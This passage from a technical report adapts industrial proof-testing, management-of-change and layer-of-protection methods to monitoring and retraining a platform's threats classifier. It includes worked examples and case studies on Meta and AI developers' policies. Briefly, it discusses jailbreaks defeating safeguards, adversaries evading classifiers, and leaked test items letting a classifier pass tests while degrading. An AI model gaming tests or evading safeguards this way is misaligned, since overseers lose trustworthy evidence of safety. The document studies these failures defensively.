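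That update requires new labels. In a separate experiment, each alarm led to an audit of 300 labelled items, followed by up to three more audits if the updated probes did not meet the required standard. Another 300 labelled items served as the test. The median episode used 600 labels and the largest used 1,500. The probes passed in 79 of 100 episodes, and in the other 21 the next step would have been to retrain the classifier. The share of harmful items caught rose in only 44 of the 79 successful episodes.

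A set of 600 labels is unlikely to be enough for a platform. In one episode, a 300-item test contained 47 harmful items, but 300 random posts from the threats platform would contain even one real threat less than a third of the time. The estimates would also need to be more precise, because the probes' probabilities were off by a little over one percentage point on average, while missed threats make up only 0.01% of unflagged posts. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that they tested only simulated drift, and that the estimates can be trusted only while the probes stay calibrated.

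They also found cases where the lack of an alarm did not mean the traffic was unchanged. When they introduced several new categories one after another, the monitor eventually stopped responding in two of five sequences. By then, the reference traffic included so much earlier harmful material that the next category did not stand out. Audits took place only after an alarm, so nobody could confirm whether the new material was doing any damage.

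### Automatic diagnostics in safety instrumented systems

Many industrial safety devices also check themselves between proof tests. A gas detector commonly sends a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so a current near zero indicates a broken wire or a lost power supply, and the control system can report it within seconds. But silicone vapour can poison one common type of sensor. The current then stays at its normal value for clean air, however much gas is present, and a technician has to apply test gas to find the fault.

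Engineers describe the limits of these checks with a number called diagnostic coverage:

diagnostic coverage = rate of dangerous failures that diagnostics detect / rate of all dangerous failures

If automatic diagnostics detect 60% of dangerous failures, the other 40% stay hidden until a proof test or a real demand. Classifier faults divide similarly into those that diagnostics can detect and those that stay hidden.

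| Gas detector | Classifier | Can an automatic check find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A broken wire takes the signal out of range | Posts time out or receive empty scores | Yes |
| The reading in clean air jumps | A model update moves all the scores | Usually |
| A poisoned sensor reads zero in gas | A new code word scores as harmless | Not reliably |

Automatic checks work best for detecting missing scores. Leong asked three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to rate prompts for risk but limited each response to 16 tokens. The models used up the limit on reasoning and returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts. Counting valid scores would reveal this immediately. Score monitors, such as Shire and Kim's check on stored harmless posts, also work well for model updates.

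Engineers can estimate diagnostic coverage for a gas detector because they know most of the ways it fails and roughly how often. But nobody knows this for a classifier, because users keep inventing new wording. A platform therefore has no sound basis for claiming that its monitors detect, say, 60% of dangerous drift, or for testing the classifier less often because the monitors have raised no alarms.

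An alarm is still a good reason to label some posts early. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second model to distinguish new posts from old ones, then labelling the posts it scores as most typical of the new period. If the safety classifier is often wrong on those, the shift is probably harmful. This uses reviewers' time well, but these posts are chosen for being unusual, so the platform would still need a random sample to measure the miss rate.

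## How often should a classifier be re-tested, and what will the test miss?

Monitors that don't use labels can miss dangerous drift, so a platform also has to test its classifier on labelled posts at planned intervals. Process engineers use a short formula to choose the test interval for a valve or gas detector. When adapted to a classifier, the formula suggests that what a test can detect often matters more than how frequently the platform runs it.

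### The formula for a perfect test

Consider a shutdown valve that develops hidden dangerous failures at a constant rate λ. If the valve works at time 0, the probability that it has failed by time t is:

1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

The approximation is good while λt is below about 0.1. After an interval τ, a technician tests the valve and repairs any failure, which returns the probability to zero. It then starts to rise again. PFDavg, the average probability that the valve fails when a demand arrives, is the average of λt over one interval:

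PFDavg ≈ (1/τ) × ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

Green and Bell (2017) explain the factor of one half more simply in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*. On average, a failure occurs midway between two tests, so it stays hidden for half the interval.

If λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour (about one failure in 114 years) and technicians test the valve yearly (τ = 8,760 hours), PFDavg is 0.0044. IEC 61511, an international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry, uses PFDavg to sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

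| Level | PFDavg |
|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |

The valve's figure falls in SIL 2. Changing the test interval can move a function to another level even if the equipment stays the same. In Green and Bell's example, a function has a failure rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Its PFDavg is 0.007 (SIL 2) with yearly tests, but 0.014 (SIL 1) with tests every two years.

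### What a proof test leaves hidden

Real tests rarely find every fault. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives several reasons. For example, technicians cannot test a canister of explosion-suppression powder without destroying it, and cannot test some other components in the usual way while the plant is running. Green and Bell add that a test may not check whether a valve closes fully.

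Proof-test coverage, C, is the fraction of hidden dangerous failures that a test reveals. The other failures remain until an overhaul restores the equipment to new condition, after an interval T. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, treat these as two separate sources of failure and add them together:

PFDavg ≈ Cλτ/2 + (1 − C)λT/2

If the yearly test on the valve has 80% coverage and the overhaul comes after ten years, the result is:

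0.8 × 0.0044 + 0.2 × 0.044 ≈ 0.012

That is nearly three times the figure for perfect tests, and it drops the valve from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The 20% of failures that the test can't reveal account for over 70% of the total. Testing every six months instead would lower PFDavg only to about 0.0105, which is still SIL 1.

Ten years is not a pessimistic choice. Gabriel, Hildebrandt and Menck (2016) report in *PFD Calculation Considering Imperfect Proof Tests* that process plants typically test devices every one to three years, or up to every five in petrochemicals, and replace or fully overhaul them after 15 to 20. They also found that few manufacturers supplied coverage figures, especially for valves, so engineers often have to estimate C even though the result depends heavily on it. A common test operates the valve and inspects it from the outside, but does not look inside or check for leaks.

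### Adapting the formula to the threats classifier

Unlike a failed valve, a degraded classifier still catches some threats. Let h be the miss rate when the classifier is healthy and d the miss rate when it is degraded. The formula in brackets now gives the share of time that the classifier spends degraded:

average miss rate ≈ h + (d − h) × [Cλτ/2 + (1 − C)λT/2]

Suppose the threats classifier misses 10% of threats when healthy and 40% when degraded, and degrades once every two years on average. The platform runs a monthly test with 60% coverage and a full yearly re-evaluation that finds every degradation. The classifier is then degraded for 0.0125 + 0.1 = 0.1125 of the time, and its average miss rate is 10% + 30% × 0.1125, or about 13.4%.

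| Testing plan | Average miss rate | Threats missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly full re-evaluation only | 17.5% | 1,750 |
| Monthly tests with 60% coverage, yearly re-evaluation | 13.4% | 1,340 |
| The same, but with weekly tests | 13.1% | 1,310 |
| The same, but with re-evaluation every six months | 11.9% | 1,190 |
| Monthly tests with 90% coverage, yearly re-evaluation | 11.3% | 1,130 |

These figures depend on the assumed rates, so only the comparison between the rows is of much use. The approximation is also slightly high because λt reaches 0.5 over a year, and an exact calculation would give 13.1% for the second row. Testing four times as often prevents about 30 misses a day, while raising coverage to 90% prevents about 210. Even hourly tests with 60% coverage would leave the average at 13.0%, because they would keep missing the same failures.

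The classifier in this example misses 10% of threats for most of the year and 40% for the rest. Its average miss rate of 13.4% is close to the draft standard's limit of 13%, even though the classifier far exceeds that limit during the 40% period. A degradation that the monthly test can't detect lasts six months on average and lets through about 550,000 extra threats.

For a full re-evaluation, the review team would need nearly five months of its spare capacity to find enough threats by random sampling in the draft standard's three languages. Twice a year is therefore close to the limit for this platform, unless it samples suspicious posts more heavily.

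### What is the coverage of a test set?

Rausand and Lundteigen show how to estimate coverage for a partial stroke test, in which a valve moves perhaps 15% of the way towards closed. That is enough to show whether the valve is stuck, and it doesn't interrupt production. They list the ways in which a valve can fail and calculate a weighted sum:

C = Σ wᵢcᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of hidden failures that are of type i, and cᵢ is the chance that the test reveals a failure of that type if one is present. For a classifier, wᵢ should also reflect how many extra threats each type lets through, because a decline in one small language does less damage than a decline in every language. The weights and chances below are invented to match the 60% in the example.

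| Type of failure | Weight | Chance that the test reveals it | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update moves the scores | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| New wording in the tested languages | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Deliberate evasion | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Decline in a language with no test items | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| All types | 100% | | 60% |

Coverage falls if nobody maintains the test set. After a year, its items no longer contain current slang, and the chance of detecting a problem with new wording might fall from 80% to 20%. Coverage would then be 42% and the average miss rate 14.6%. The test would look the same to whoever runs it, and the classifier would probably pass more often.

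Leaked test items are harder to notice. If test posts end up in the training data, the classifier may learn to recognise those posts and pass the test even after it has become worse at detecting other threats. If leakage halved every chance in the table, coverage would be 30% and the average miss rate 15.4%. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical AI developer could show that the risk of misuse is low. To guard against leakage, the developer does not train on the red team's attacks, except through the same routine patching that follows any newly discovered jailbreak.

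Adding the missing language would help more than any other repair in this example. If the new items revealed 80% of failures in that language, coverage would rise from 60% to 76%, and the average miss rate would fall to 12.3%.

Under the formula, any failure that the monthly test misses stays hidden until the full re-evaluation. That is accurate for a language with no test items, but too pessimistic if the test missed the failure only because that month's sample was small or unlucky. If each monthly test had an independent 60% chance of revealing any degradation, the average miss rate would be about 11.5% even without yearly re-evaluations. A platform should therefore replace many of its test items with newly sampled posts each month, so that the next test has a good chance of revealing a problem that one sample missed.

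### Do the formula's assumptions hold?

Rausand and Lundteigen call the usual assumptions about proof tests unrealistic but sometimes "realistic enough". For a classifier, some of these assumptions hold better than others.

**A constant failure rate** is hard to estimate from one classifier. Green and Bell give an example with 750 similar devices over ten years, where 14 dangerous failures imply a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A platform may have only one threats classifier. If it degraded once every two years, the platform would see about five degradations in a decade, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every six years to slightly more than one a year. The rate also changes, because elections, product launches and vendor updates bring new problems.

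The formula works better for gradual decline. If the miss rate climbs steadily by 15 percentage points a year and a yearly re-evaluation returns it to its starting level, the average miss rate is 17.5%, the same as in the first row of the testing plans above, where the miss rate jumps by 30 points once every two years. Early in a gradual decline, however, the change may be too small for a test to distinguish from chance.

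**Test conditions that match real demands.** Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Testing and Maintenance* that nobody would want to test the fire detectors on an offshore platform by starting a fire. Testing a classifier is easier because testers can give it an exact copy of a real threat. The rest of the system may still differ from the one in live use. An offline test can bypass the software that identifies a post's language, reads text in images or cuts off long posts. Real users also change what they write in response to the classifier, and a fixed test set misses those changes.

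The formula assumes that repair leaves the barrier as good as new. A technician can replace a broken valve with one of the same design, but retraining a classifier on the threats it missed produces a different classifier, which may miss threats that the old one caught. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511, since revised, makes the general point that people modify software rather than maintain it (IEC, 2003). In the formula, the miss rate also returns to 10% as soon as the platform finds a problem, but the platform needs time to make the repair and another test to show that it worked.

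**The assumption that demands are rare** clearly fails. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) describes the three modes of operation defined in IEC 61511. In low-demand mode, a safety function acts only on demand, and demands arrive at most once a year. In high-demand mode, it acts on demand but more than once a year. In continuous mode, it keeps the process safe as part of normal operation. The threats classifier receives 10,000 demands a day, so it is far into high-demand mode.

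PFDavg suits low-demand mode because a proof test will usually find a hidden failure before the next demand. A degraded threats classifier, by contrast, lets through about two extra threats a minute from the moment it degrades. Lundteigen and colleagues show how quickly the required testing grows, using the example of a system that releases gas to a flare. With two demands a year, the system needs a test about every 2,400 hours, and with 20 demands a year, about every 240 hours. If the tolerable accident rate is also ten times lower, it needs daily tests, which they consider unrealistic, partly because such frequent testing would wear out the equipment.

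For high-demand mode, the standard also permits PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. This doesn't suit a classifier well either, because even a healthy one misses about 42 threats an hour. Multiplying the average miss rate by the number of threats, as in the table of testing plans, is more useful, but it assumes that threats arrive at the same rate whether the classifier is healthy or degraded. If word spreads that threats are getting through and people post twice as many while the classifier is degraded, the average miss rate rises from 13.4% to 16.1%, and the platform misses about 1,790 threats a day.

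Lundteigen and colleagues suggest counting successful responses to real demands as tests. This makes sense for a valve, because operators can see that it closed. But a platform sees only the threats its classifier caught, so real threats can serve as test items only if reviewers also label a random sample of unflagged posts.

### Why a calendar is not enough

The formula also depends on a distinction between two causes of failure. According to IEC, random hardware failures result from physical degradation such as wear. They occur at unpredictable times but at a predictable rate across many components. Systematic failures follow deterministically from a particular cause, such as an error in a specification or in software, and only a modification can eliminate them. IEC holds that their rate can't be estimated statistically, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict.

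Nearly all of a classifier's failures are systematic, since it generally gives the same text the same score every time. The λ in the example is therefore much less well justified than the failure rate of a valve. One could defend it for ordinary changes in vocabulary, which have many small and mostly unrelated causes, but it is much harder to defend for a vendor's update or an organised attempt to evade the classifier.

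Engineers can often reproduce a systematic failure by recreating its cause. For a planned update, a platform can do this by running the new version on stored posts before release. If it waits for the next monthly test instead, an update that raises the miss rate to 40% will let through about 45,000 extra threats on average. The platform should also test after other events that could cause a sudden change, such as a launch in a new language, a monitor's alarm or the discovery of a new evasion.

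Lundteigen and Rausand describe an industry trend from calendar-based testing towards testing based on the condition of the equipment. A platform should not abandon calendar-based testing entirely, because some declines produce no visible event or alarm. IEC suggests safety assessments both after modifications and at periodic intervals. In the example with monthly tests at 60% coverage, if warning signs led the platform to detect half of the otherwise hidden degradations within a month, the average miss rate would fall from 13.4% to about 12.1%.

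For the threats platform, a reasonable schedule might look like this:

| Test | When | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of labelled posts | Daily, and before each planned update | To detect changes to the model, service or threshold |
| Fresh random posts and newly discovered evasions | Monthly | To detect problems with new wording |
| Full re-evaluation in every language the platform relies on | Every six months, and after a serious warning | To find what the other tests leave hidden |

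Reviewers could collect a sixth of the full re-evaluation sample each month and use those posts for the monthly test. Each month's posts would contain about 170 threats per language, which is too few to check the 13% limit precisely but plenty to tell a miss rate of 10% from one of 40%.

### What have AI developers published?

Anthropic combines a regular schedule with triggers, but its published deadlines are for risk reports. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it promises a Risk Report every three to six months, which discusses how effective its safeguards are. It will also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For certain risks from models it uses internally, it has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model is significantly more dangerous than earlier ones.

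The policy also commits Anthropic to keeping its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first ones. It relies on red-teaming, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and threat intelligence for ongoing assessment. This approach is sensible against adversaries, but the commitment sets no miss rate or testing interval.

An earlier version of the policy required evaluations of model capabilities, not classifier performance, every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that the company completed one round three days late and, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The coverage formula shows that a longer interval can be justified if the tests improve, although doubling it after a missed deadline invites suspicion. If the threats platform tested every two months instead of monthly, it would need to raise coverage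 only from 60% to 66% to keep the same average miss rate. A verifier should ask for evidence that the extra time produced better tests.

Clymer and colleagues favour continuous evaluation, because it is difficult to estimate how risk changes between periodic tests. In their example, a red team keeps looking for weaknesses after release and can buy jailbreaks on black markets. The developer updates its models every 24 hours to block newly discovered attacks. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed an agreed threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

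They call the one-month figure arbitrary, but they test it by simulating a deployment in which someone discovers a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards at once. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a response within one month is fast enough. It takes that long because they model novices who need weeks or months of the AI's help to cause large-scale harm.

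This is a better way to choose an interval than copying another company's, because it starts from how long people have to respond before the harm occurs. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a similar rule for automatic diagnostics, which count in one standard safety calculation only if staff can detect and repair the fault within the "process safety time". But someone who posts a threat of violence may act on it the same day. No schedule of labelled tests could be that fast, so for the most urgent threats the platform must rely on user reports and other safeguards that work when the classifier does not. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving harms as an open question.

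## What should happen before a classifier is retrained or its threshold moved?

When a test shows that a classifier has become worse, the platform will usually retrain it or move its threshold, and either change can introduce a new failure. Process plants face the same problem with repairs and upgrades, and they control it through management of change. *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a note by the consultancy Primatech on which safeguards a plant may count on, defines this as the formal process for reviewing, documenting and approving modifications before anyone makes them.

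### The American rule

The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, requires employers that handle highly hazardous chemicals to have written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, operating procedures and facilities. Before any change is made, the procedures must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any modifications to operating procedures, the time it needs, and who must authorise it. The employer must also train affected workers, including contractors, before the changed part of the process starts up, and update the documents that describe it.

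The rule exempts "replacements in kind", such as a new valve of the same specification. For larger modifications, OSHA also requires a review before start-up to confirm that the equipment matches its design, the procedures are adequate and training is complete.

The rule leaves much of this to the employer. It requires authorisation and a time period, but doesn't specify who should give the authorisation or what happens when the period ends. A sensible procedure gives every temporary change an end date, after which the plant returns to its original state unless someone makes a new request. IEC 61511 likewise requires authorisation and an analysis of a modification's effect on safety before the work begins.

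### Which changes to a classifier count?

Moving the same model to another server is the closest thing to a replacement in kind. Shire and Kim found that changing the type of graphics processor barely affected a probe's false-positive rate. A platform can check this for its own classifier by rescoring stored posts. A retrained model is not a replacement in kind, even if it has the same design and size, because it may give any post a different score.

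The table lists the changes that should go through review, and the parts of the draft performance standard that need fresh evidence after each.

| Change | Fresh evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Retraining | Functionality and reliability in every language, on posts not used in training, and survivability against evasions that staff had already blocked |
| New threshold | Functionality and reliability from saved scores, and human review at the new volume |
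| Revised policy text | New labels for the test posts, then functionality and reliability, and human review under the new definition |
| New language | Every criterion, with a new test set and reviewers who can read the language |
| New backbone | Functionality and reliability after resetting the threshold, availability, survivability under heavy traffic, and independence |
| Vendor update | The same as for a new backbone |
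| New prompt or token limit | Functionality and reliability, especially on long posts, and availability |

A revised policy needs new labels first because a classifier that followed the new policy perfectly would score worse against the old labels. Token limits are easy to overlook because engineers may see them as a cost control. A platform can't review a vendor's silent update in advance, so the review has to begin when the daily check on stored posts raises an alarm.

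The classifier's owner should approve most of these changes, but not ones the owner requested. Adding a new language or changing the definition of a threat alters the performance standard, so those changes should also go to the independent verifier.

### A threshold change from request to rollback

Suppose the platform's Arabic reviewers must work overtime to keep up, while its English reviewers have time to spare. An engineer asks to raise the threshold for Arabic posts and lower it for English ones. The request covers OSHA's five points. Its technical basis is the reviewers' workload, and its effect on safety is the expected change in missed threats. Shift plans will change, the new thresholds will last 60 days, and the owner must authorise them.

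The first step is to **compare the old and new thresholds on the same posts**. The platform already has scores for its labelled test posts, so staff only have to count how many fall on each side of each threshold. The table scales the results up to a full day, assuming that all posts are in three languages.

| | Threats | Missed now | Missed after | Wrong flags now | Wrong flags after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
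| English | 7,000 | 700 | 630 | 69,900 | 83,900 |
| Spanish | 2,000 | 200 | 200 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Arabic | 1,000 | 100 | 150 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 99,900 | 108,900 |

The overall miss rate falls from 10% to 9.8%, and the reviewers can handle the extra flags. But the miss rate for Arabic rises to 15%, above the draft standard's limit of 13%.

Using the same posts also makes small changes easier to detect. If the true miss rate rose from 10% to 12%, two separate samples of 1,000 threats would differ by 20 misses on average, but chance could easily shift that difference by 27 in either direction. With the same 1,000 threats, staff would see about 20 specific threats change from caught to missed.

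They should then read those threats and sort them by type of harm. Suppose 10 of the 70 newly caught English threats name a person, place or time, and so do 20 of the 50 newly missed Arabic ones. The platform would miss 20 fewer threats a day overall, but 10 more of those that are this specific.

The next step is **parallel running**, in which the system applies both sets of thresholds to live posts for a week but acts only on the old ones. About 5,050 Arabic posts a day score between the old and new thresholds. Reviewers still receive these posts, so their decisions show which threats the platform would stop catching, about 350 over the week. The 14,000 extra English posts a day don't normally reach reviewers, so someone has to label a sample of them.

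This evidence about a higher threshold is available only before the change, because afterwards the 50 newly missed Arabic threats a day would be hidden among nearly ten million unflagged posts. However, parallel running doesn't show how users would respond to the change, because they see no difference, and it doesn't put the extra flags in the review queue.

The owner rejects the Arabic change, asks for more Arabic reviewers, and approves the English change for 60 days. The approval allows the engineer on duty to restore the old threshold without asking anyone if reviewers take longer than 30 minutes to decide on flagged posts. On the fourth day, a football final brings many angry posts, the wait reaches 50 minutes, and the engineer restores the old threshold. The log records the reason, and anyone who wants to try the change again must submit a new request.

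Undoing a retraining is harder than undoing a threshold change, because the platform must have kept the old model, its threshold and the software that runs it. In either case, restoring the classifier doesn't reverse the decisions made in the meantime. If the platform had raised the Arabic threshold for four days, staff would still have to review about 20,000 posts to find the 200 extra threats that the higher threshold let through.

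### Why a better average can hide new misses

Retraining can make a classifier miss threats it used to catch, whereas lowering its threshold can't, because a post that reached the old threshold also reaches the lower one.

Suppose the old version misses 100 of 1,000 test threats and the retrained version misses 80. The new version might catch 60 threats that the old one missed but miss 40 that the old one caught. At 10,000 threats a day, that would mean 600 newly caught and 400 newly missed. The improvement is also uncertain, because two equally good versions would produce a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 by chance about 6% of the time.

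The 40 new misses could be unrelated, or they could all use the same wording, which would be much worse because anyone who discovers that wording can use it repeatedly. Staff should therefore read every new miss in the test and hold back the release if they find a pattern, even if the average has improved. They should also compare each version with both the previous one and the one the owner first approved, because small losses can add up over several versions.

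### Meta's lower thresholds after October 2023

After the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, violent and graphic posts surged on Meta's platforms. Meta responded by lowering the confidence threshold at which its classifiers removed content. According to the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, the change covered the policies on violent and graphic content, hate speech, incitement, and bullying. It applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages.

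The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2024) concerns an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the Gaza hospital. A classifier removed the video. When the user appealed, Meta's system automatically rejected the appeal because classifiers rated the post highly likely to be a violation, and no person had looked at it. After the Board selected the case, Meta concluded it should not have removed the video and restored it with a warning screen.

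The Board accepted that a crisis can justify exceptional temporary measures, but it found that Meta had not done enough to protect posts that raise awareness of possible war crimes. Meta had reduced the harm of some wrong removals by not counting them towards account suspensions, which the Board considered helpful but insufficient.

It thought the lower threshold may have contributed to the error in this case. But Meta reported "a high confidence level" when it rejected the appeal, so the classifier might have removed the video under the old threshold too. The automatic appeal is a clearer failure, because an appeal is supposed to correct the classifier's mistakes and can't do that reliably if a classifier score also decides the outcome.

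Meta described the lower thresholds as temporary but had not restored the old ones by 11 December, about two months after the attacks. PBS's *Meta's Oversight Board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos* quotes a statement in which Meta said it would give no further updates on the case because the Oversight Board had made no recommendations. The Board did repeat an earlier request for figures on how many automated removals Meta reverses after human review. Without such figures, one case can't show how many legitimate posts the lower thresholds removed or how many harmful ones they caught.

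### Meta's higher thresholds in 2025

In January 2025 Meta moved in the other direction. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024, excluding large spam attacks, may have been mistakes. To reduce these mistakes, the company raised thresholds, sometimes required several layers of review before removal, and switched off automated systems that made too many errors. It also began to rely more on user reports for less severe violations.

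Meta reported that mistakes in the United States fell by half by the end of March, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the total reduction at more than 75%. But a company can reduce its mistakes by removing less, so the precision of its removals is a better measure. Meta estimated that this precision was between 80% and 90% in December 2024. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives worldwide figures of more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. If these figures are comparable, precision may have improved only modestly.

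The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, compared the six months before and after the change. According to Ynetnews, it found that automatic removals of harmful content fell from 35 million to 17.2 million, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. Even if a fifth of the earlier removals (7 million) were mistakes, eliminating them all would explain less than half of the fall. Much of the rest was probably content that Meta would have been right to remove under its earlier rules, some of which it had also relaxed.

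The change in harmful content is less clear. The table shows violent and graphic content as a share of views on Facebook, with Meta's explanation for each change.

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in reviewer training and procedures |
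| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled, and Meta attributes part of the first increase to its effort to reduce mistakes. But so much else changed that these figures can't isolate the effect of the thresholds. Most other categories were stable in early 2025.

The fourfold rise in threats to US lawmakers that CCDH found has a similar problem. Its sample also grew from 2.2 million to 5.6 million comments, partly because Meta had begun to recommend more political content, so threats per comment rose by only about two thirds. Language models labelled the comments with about 79% accuracy, and Meta questions the study's conclusions.

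Meta could have answered much of this by first running the new thresholds in parallel with the old ones. It was still removing the posts that the new thresholds would leave up, so it could have had people label a sample of them and count how many were harmful. Whether it did is not public. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the January changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", without public information about any prior assessment of their effects on human rights. The Board also asked Meta to examine whether less automated detection would have uneven effects across countries, particularly those in conflict.

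### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise updates to medical AI in advance instead of reviewing each one separately. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022, and the current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

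A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific modifications, the second sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and the third assesses their benefits and risks. According to FDA slides, this assessment must cover each modification separately and all of them together. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the previous version of the guidance, specifies that the test methods must include acceptance criteria fixed in advance. That version covered both updates that people make and updates that software makes automatically.

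The FDA has authorised these plans through all three of its main routes for approving devices, Healthcare Dive reports. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the manufacturer of Fibresolve, which helps to diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, retrained it under such a plan. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity (one minus the miss rate) and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the manufacturer had to check that the new version was not inferior to the old one in each subgroup of patients.

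The threats platform could adopt a similar plan for monthly retraining. The verifier would approve the method once, provided the policy, languages and backbone stay the same. Each new version would have to meet the limits in every language, and staff would have to read its new misses. Anything outside those bounds would need a full review.

The main limitation of a plan is that it covers only changes someone has anticipated. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that developers of innovative medical AI often can't anticipate them. (EU law has a comparable exception to its rules on "substantial modification", as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains.) A platform can predict that it will need to add new slang to the training data without knowing what next month's slang will be, and that may be specific enough for a plan.

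Regulators are still working out how to apply this approach to generative AI. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes a 2026 FDA discussion paper that suggests rerunning benchmark tests on modified devices. The paper also raises the question of how to evaluate an AI system that supervises another one, which is similar to verifying a chatbot's guardrail.

### Can formal review keep up with attackers?

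People who want to evade a classifier can find new wording within days, so a week of parallel running could let many threats through. In the earlier example where users reword one threat in five, the platform misses an extra 1,800 threats a day, or 12,600 in a week. Delay matters in real crises too. The Oversight Board found that Meta acted too slowly during the British riots of 2024. Meta designated the UK a high-risk location on 6 August, after users had already posted all three of the inciting posts that the Board later reviewed.

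OSHA's paragraph on management of change requires employers to address all five points "prior to any change". It makes no exception for emergencies, although the usual suggestion is to make an emergency change immediately and review it afterwards. But an employer could address the points briefly, and most of the delay in reviewing a classifier comes from labelling new posts and running versions in parallel. Scoring a few thousand stored posts takes minutes. That check is worth doing even in an emergency, because a fix that wrongly flags another 0.2% of harmless posts would add about 20,000 flags a day and use up nearly all of the reviewers' spare capacity.

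Reviewing emergency changes afterwards also works only if somebody does it. Once the crisis has passed, there is little pressure to look at the fix again, and Meta's thresholds from October 2023 show how a temporary measure can persist. An emergency change should therefore expire automatically, perhaps after seven days, unless a full review has approved it. Two people should authorise the change, and the platform should test its standard emergency settings in advance, as the draft standard already requires for the lower threshold.

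With those conditions, the reply is convincing for changes that make the classifier flag more posts, provided that a person checks the extra flags. If the platform removes posts automatically, users need to be able to appeal to a person. The case for emergency changes that make the classifier flag fewer posts is much weaker, because the resulting misses are hard to find. An overwhelmed review team can read the highest-scoring posts first and leave the others in the queue instead of raising the threshold immediately.

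## Can a classifier count as an independent protection layer?

Even after testing a safeguard and controlling changes to it, a company has to decide how much to rely on it. In the process industries, the usual method is layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which companies developed in the 1990s. Under LOPA, a safeguard counts toward risk reduction only if it is an independent protection layer (IPL). AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, defines an IPL as a device, system or action that can stop an accident independently of what started it and of any other layer. The threats classifier meets some of the criteria, but it doesn't achieve the minimum risk reduction once drift and reviewers' mistakes are included.

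### A LOPA calculation

Kazarians and Busby (2018), in *Use of Simplified Risk Assessment Methodology in the Process Industry*, give the basic formula:

accident frequency = frequency of the cause × modifiers × failure probabilities of the credited layers

Modifiers include the chance that leaking gas ignites and the chance that somebody is nearby. If the result exceeds the company's target, it needs to add a layer or improve an existing one. In one typical set of targets, an accident that kills one person may happen at most once in 10,000 years.

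*The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces an example from a draft of IEC 61511 in which pressure in a chemical reactor rises until a column ruptures and releases flammable vapour. Either a loss of cooling water or a fault in the steam control can start the pressure rise.

| | Loss of cooling water | Steam control fails |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the cause, per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
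| Chance of an ignition source | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Control system fails to shut off the steam | 0.1 | No credit |
| Operator fails to respond to an alarm | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that somebody is nearby | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Accidents per year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |

The control system gets no credit when its own failure starts the accident. The draft still credits the alarm in that case, which looks like a mistake because the alarm sounds when cooling water runs low, and a steam fault doesn't affect the cooling water. Without credit for the alarm, the frequency is 1 in 100,000 per year.

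The draft also gives the customary minimum for an IPL, which is at least a tenfold reduction in risk (a failure probability of at most 0.1) and availability at least 90% of the time. To be cautious, companies usually round failure probabilities up to the next power of ten, so Kazarians and Busby would enter 0.07 as 0.1. By the same rule, a safeguard that fails 12% of the time rounds up to 1 and gets no credit.

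### The threats classifier on the seven attributes

AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety lists seven core attributes of an IPL. The table uses Kazarians and Busby's explanations of them and assumes the platform follows the draft performance standard.
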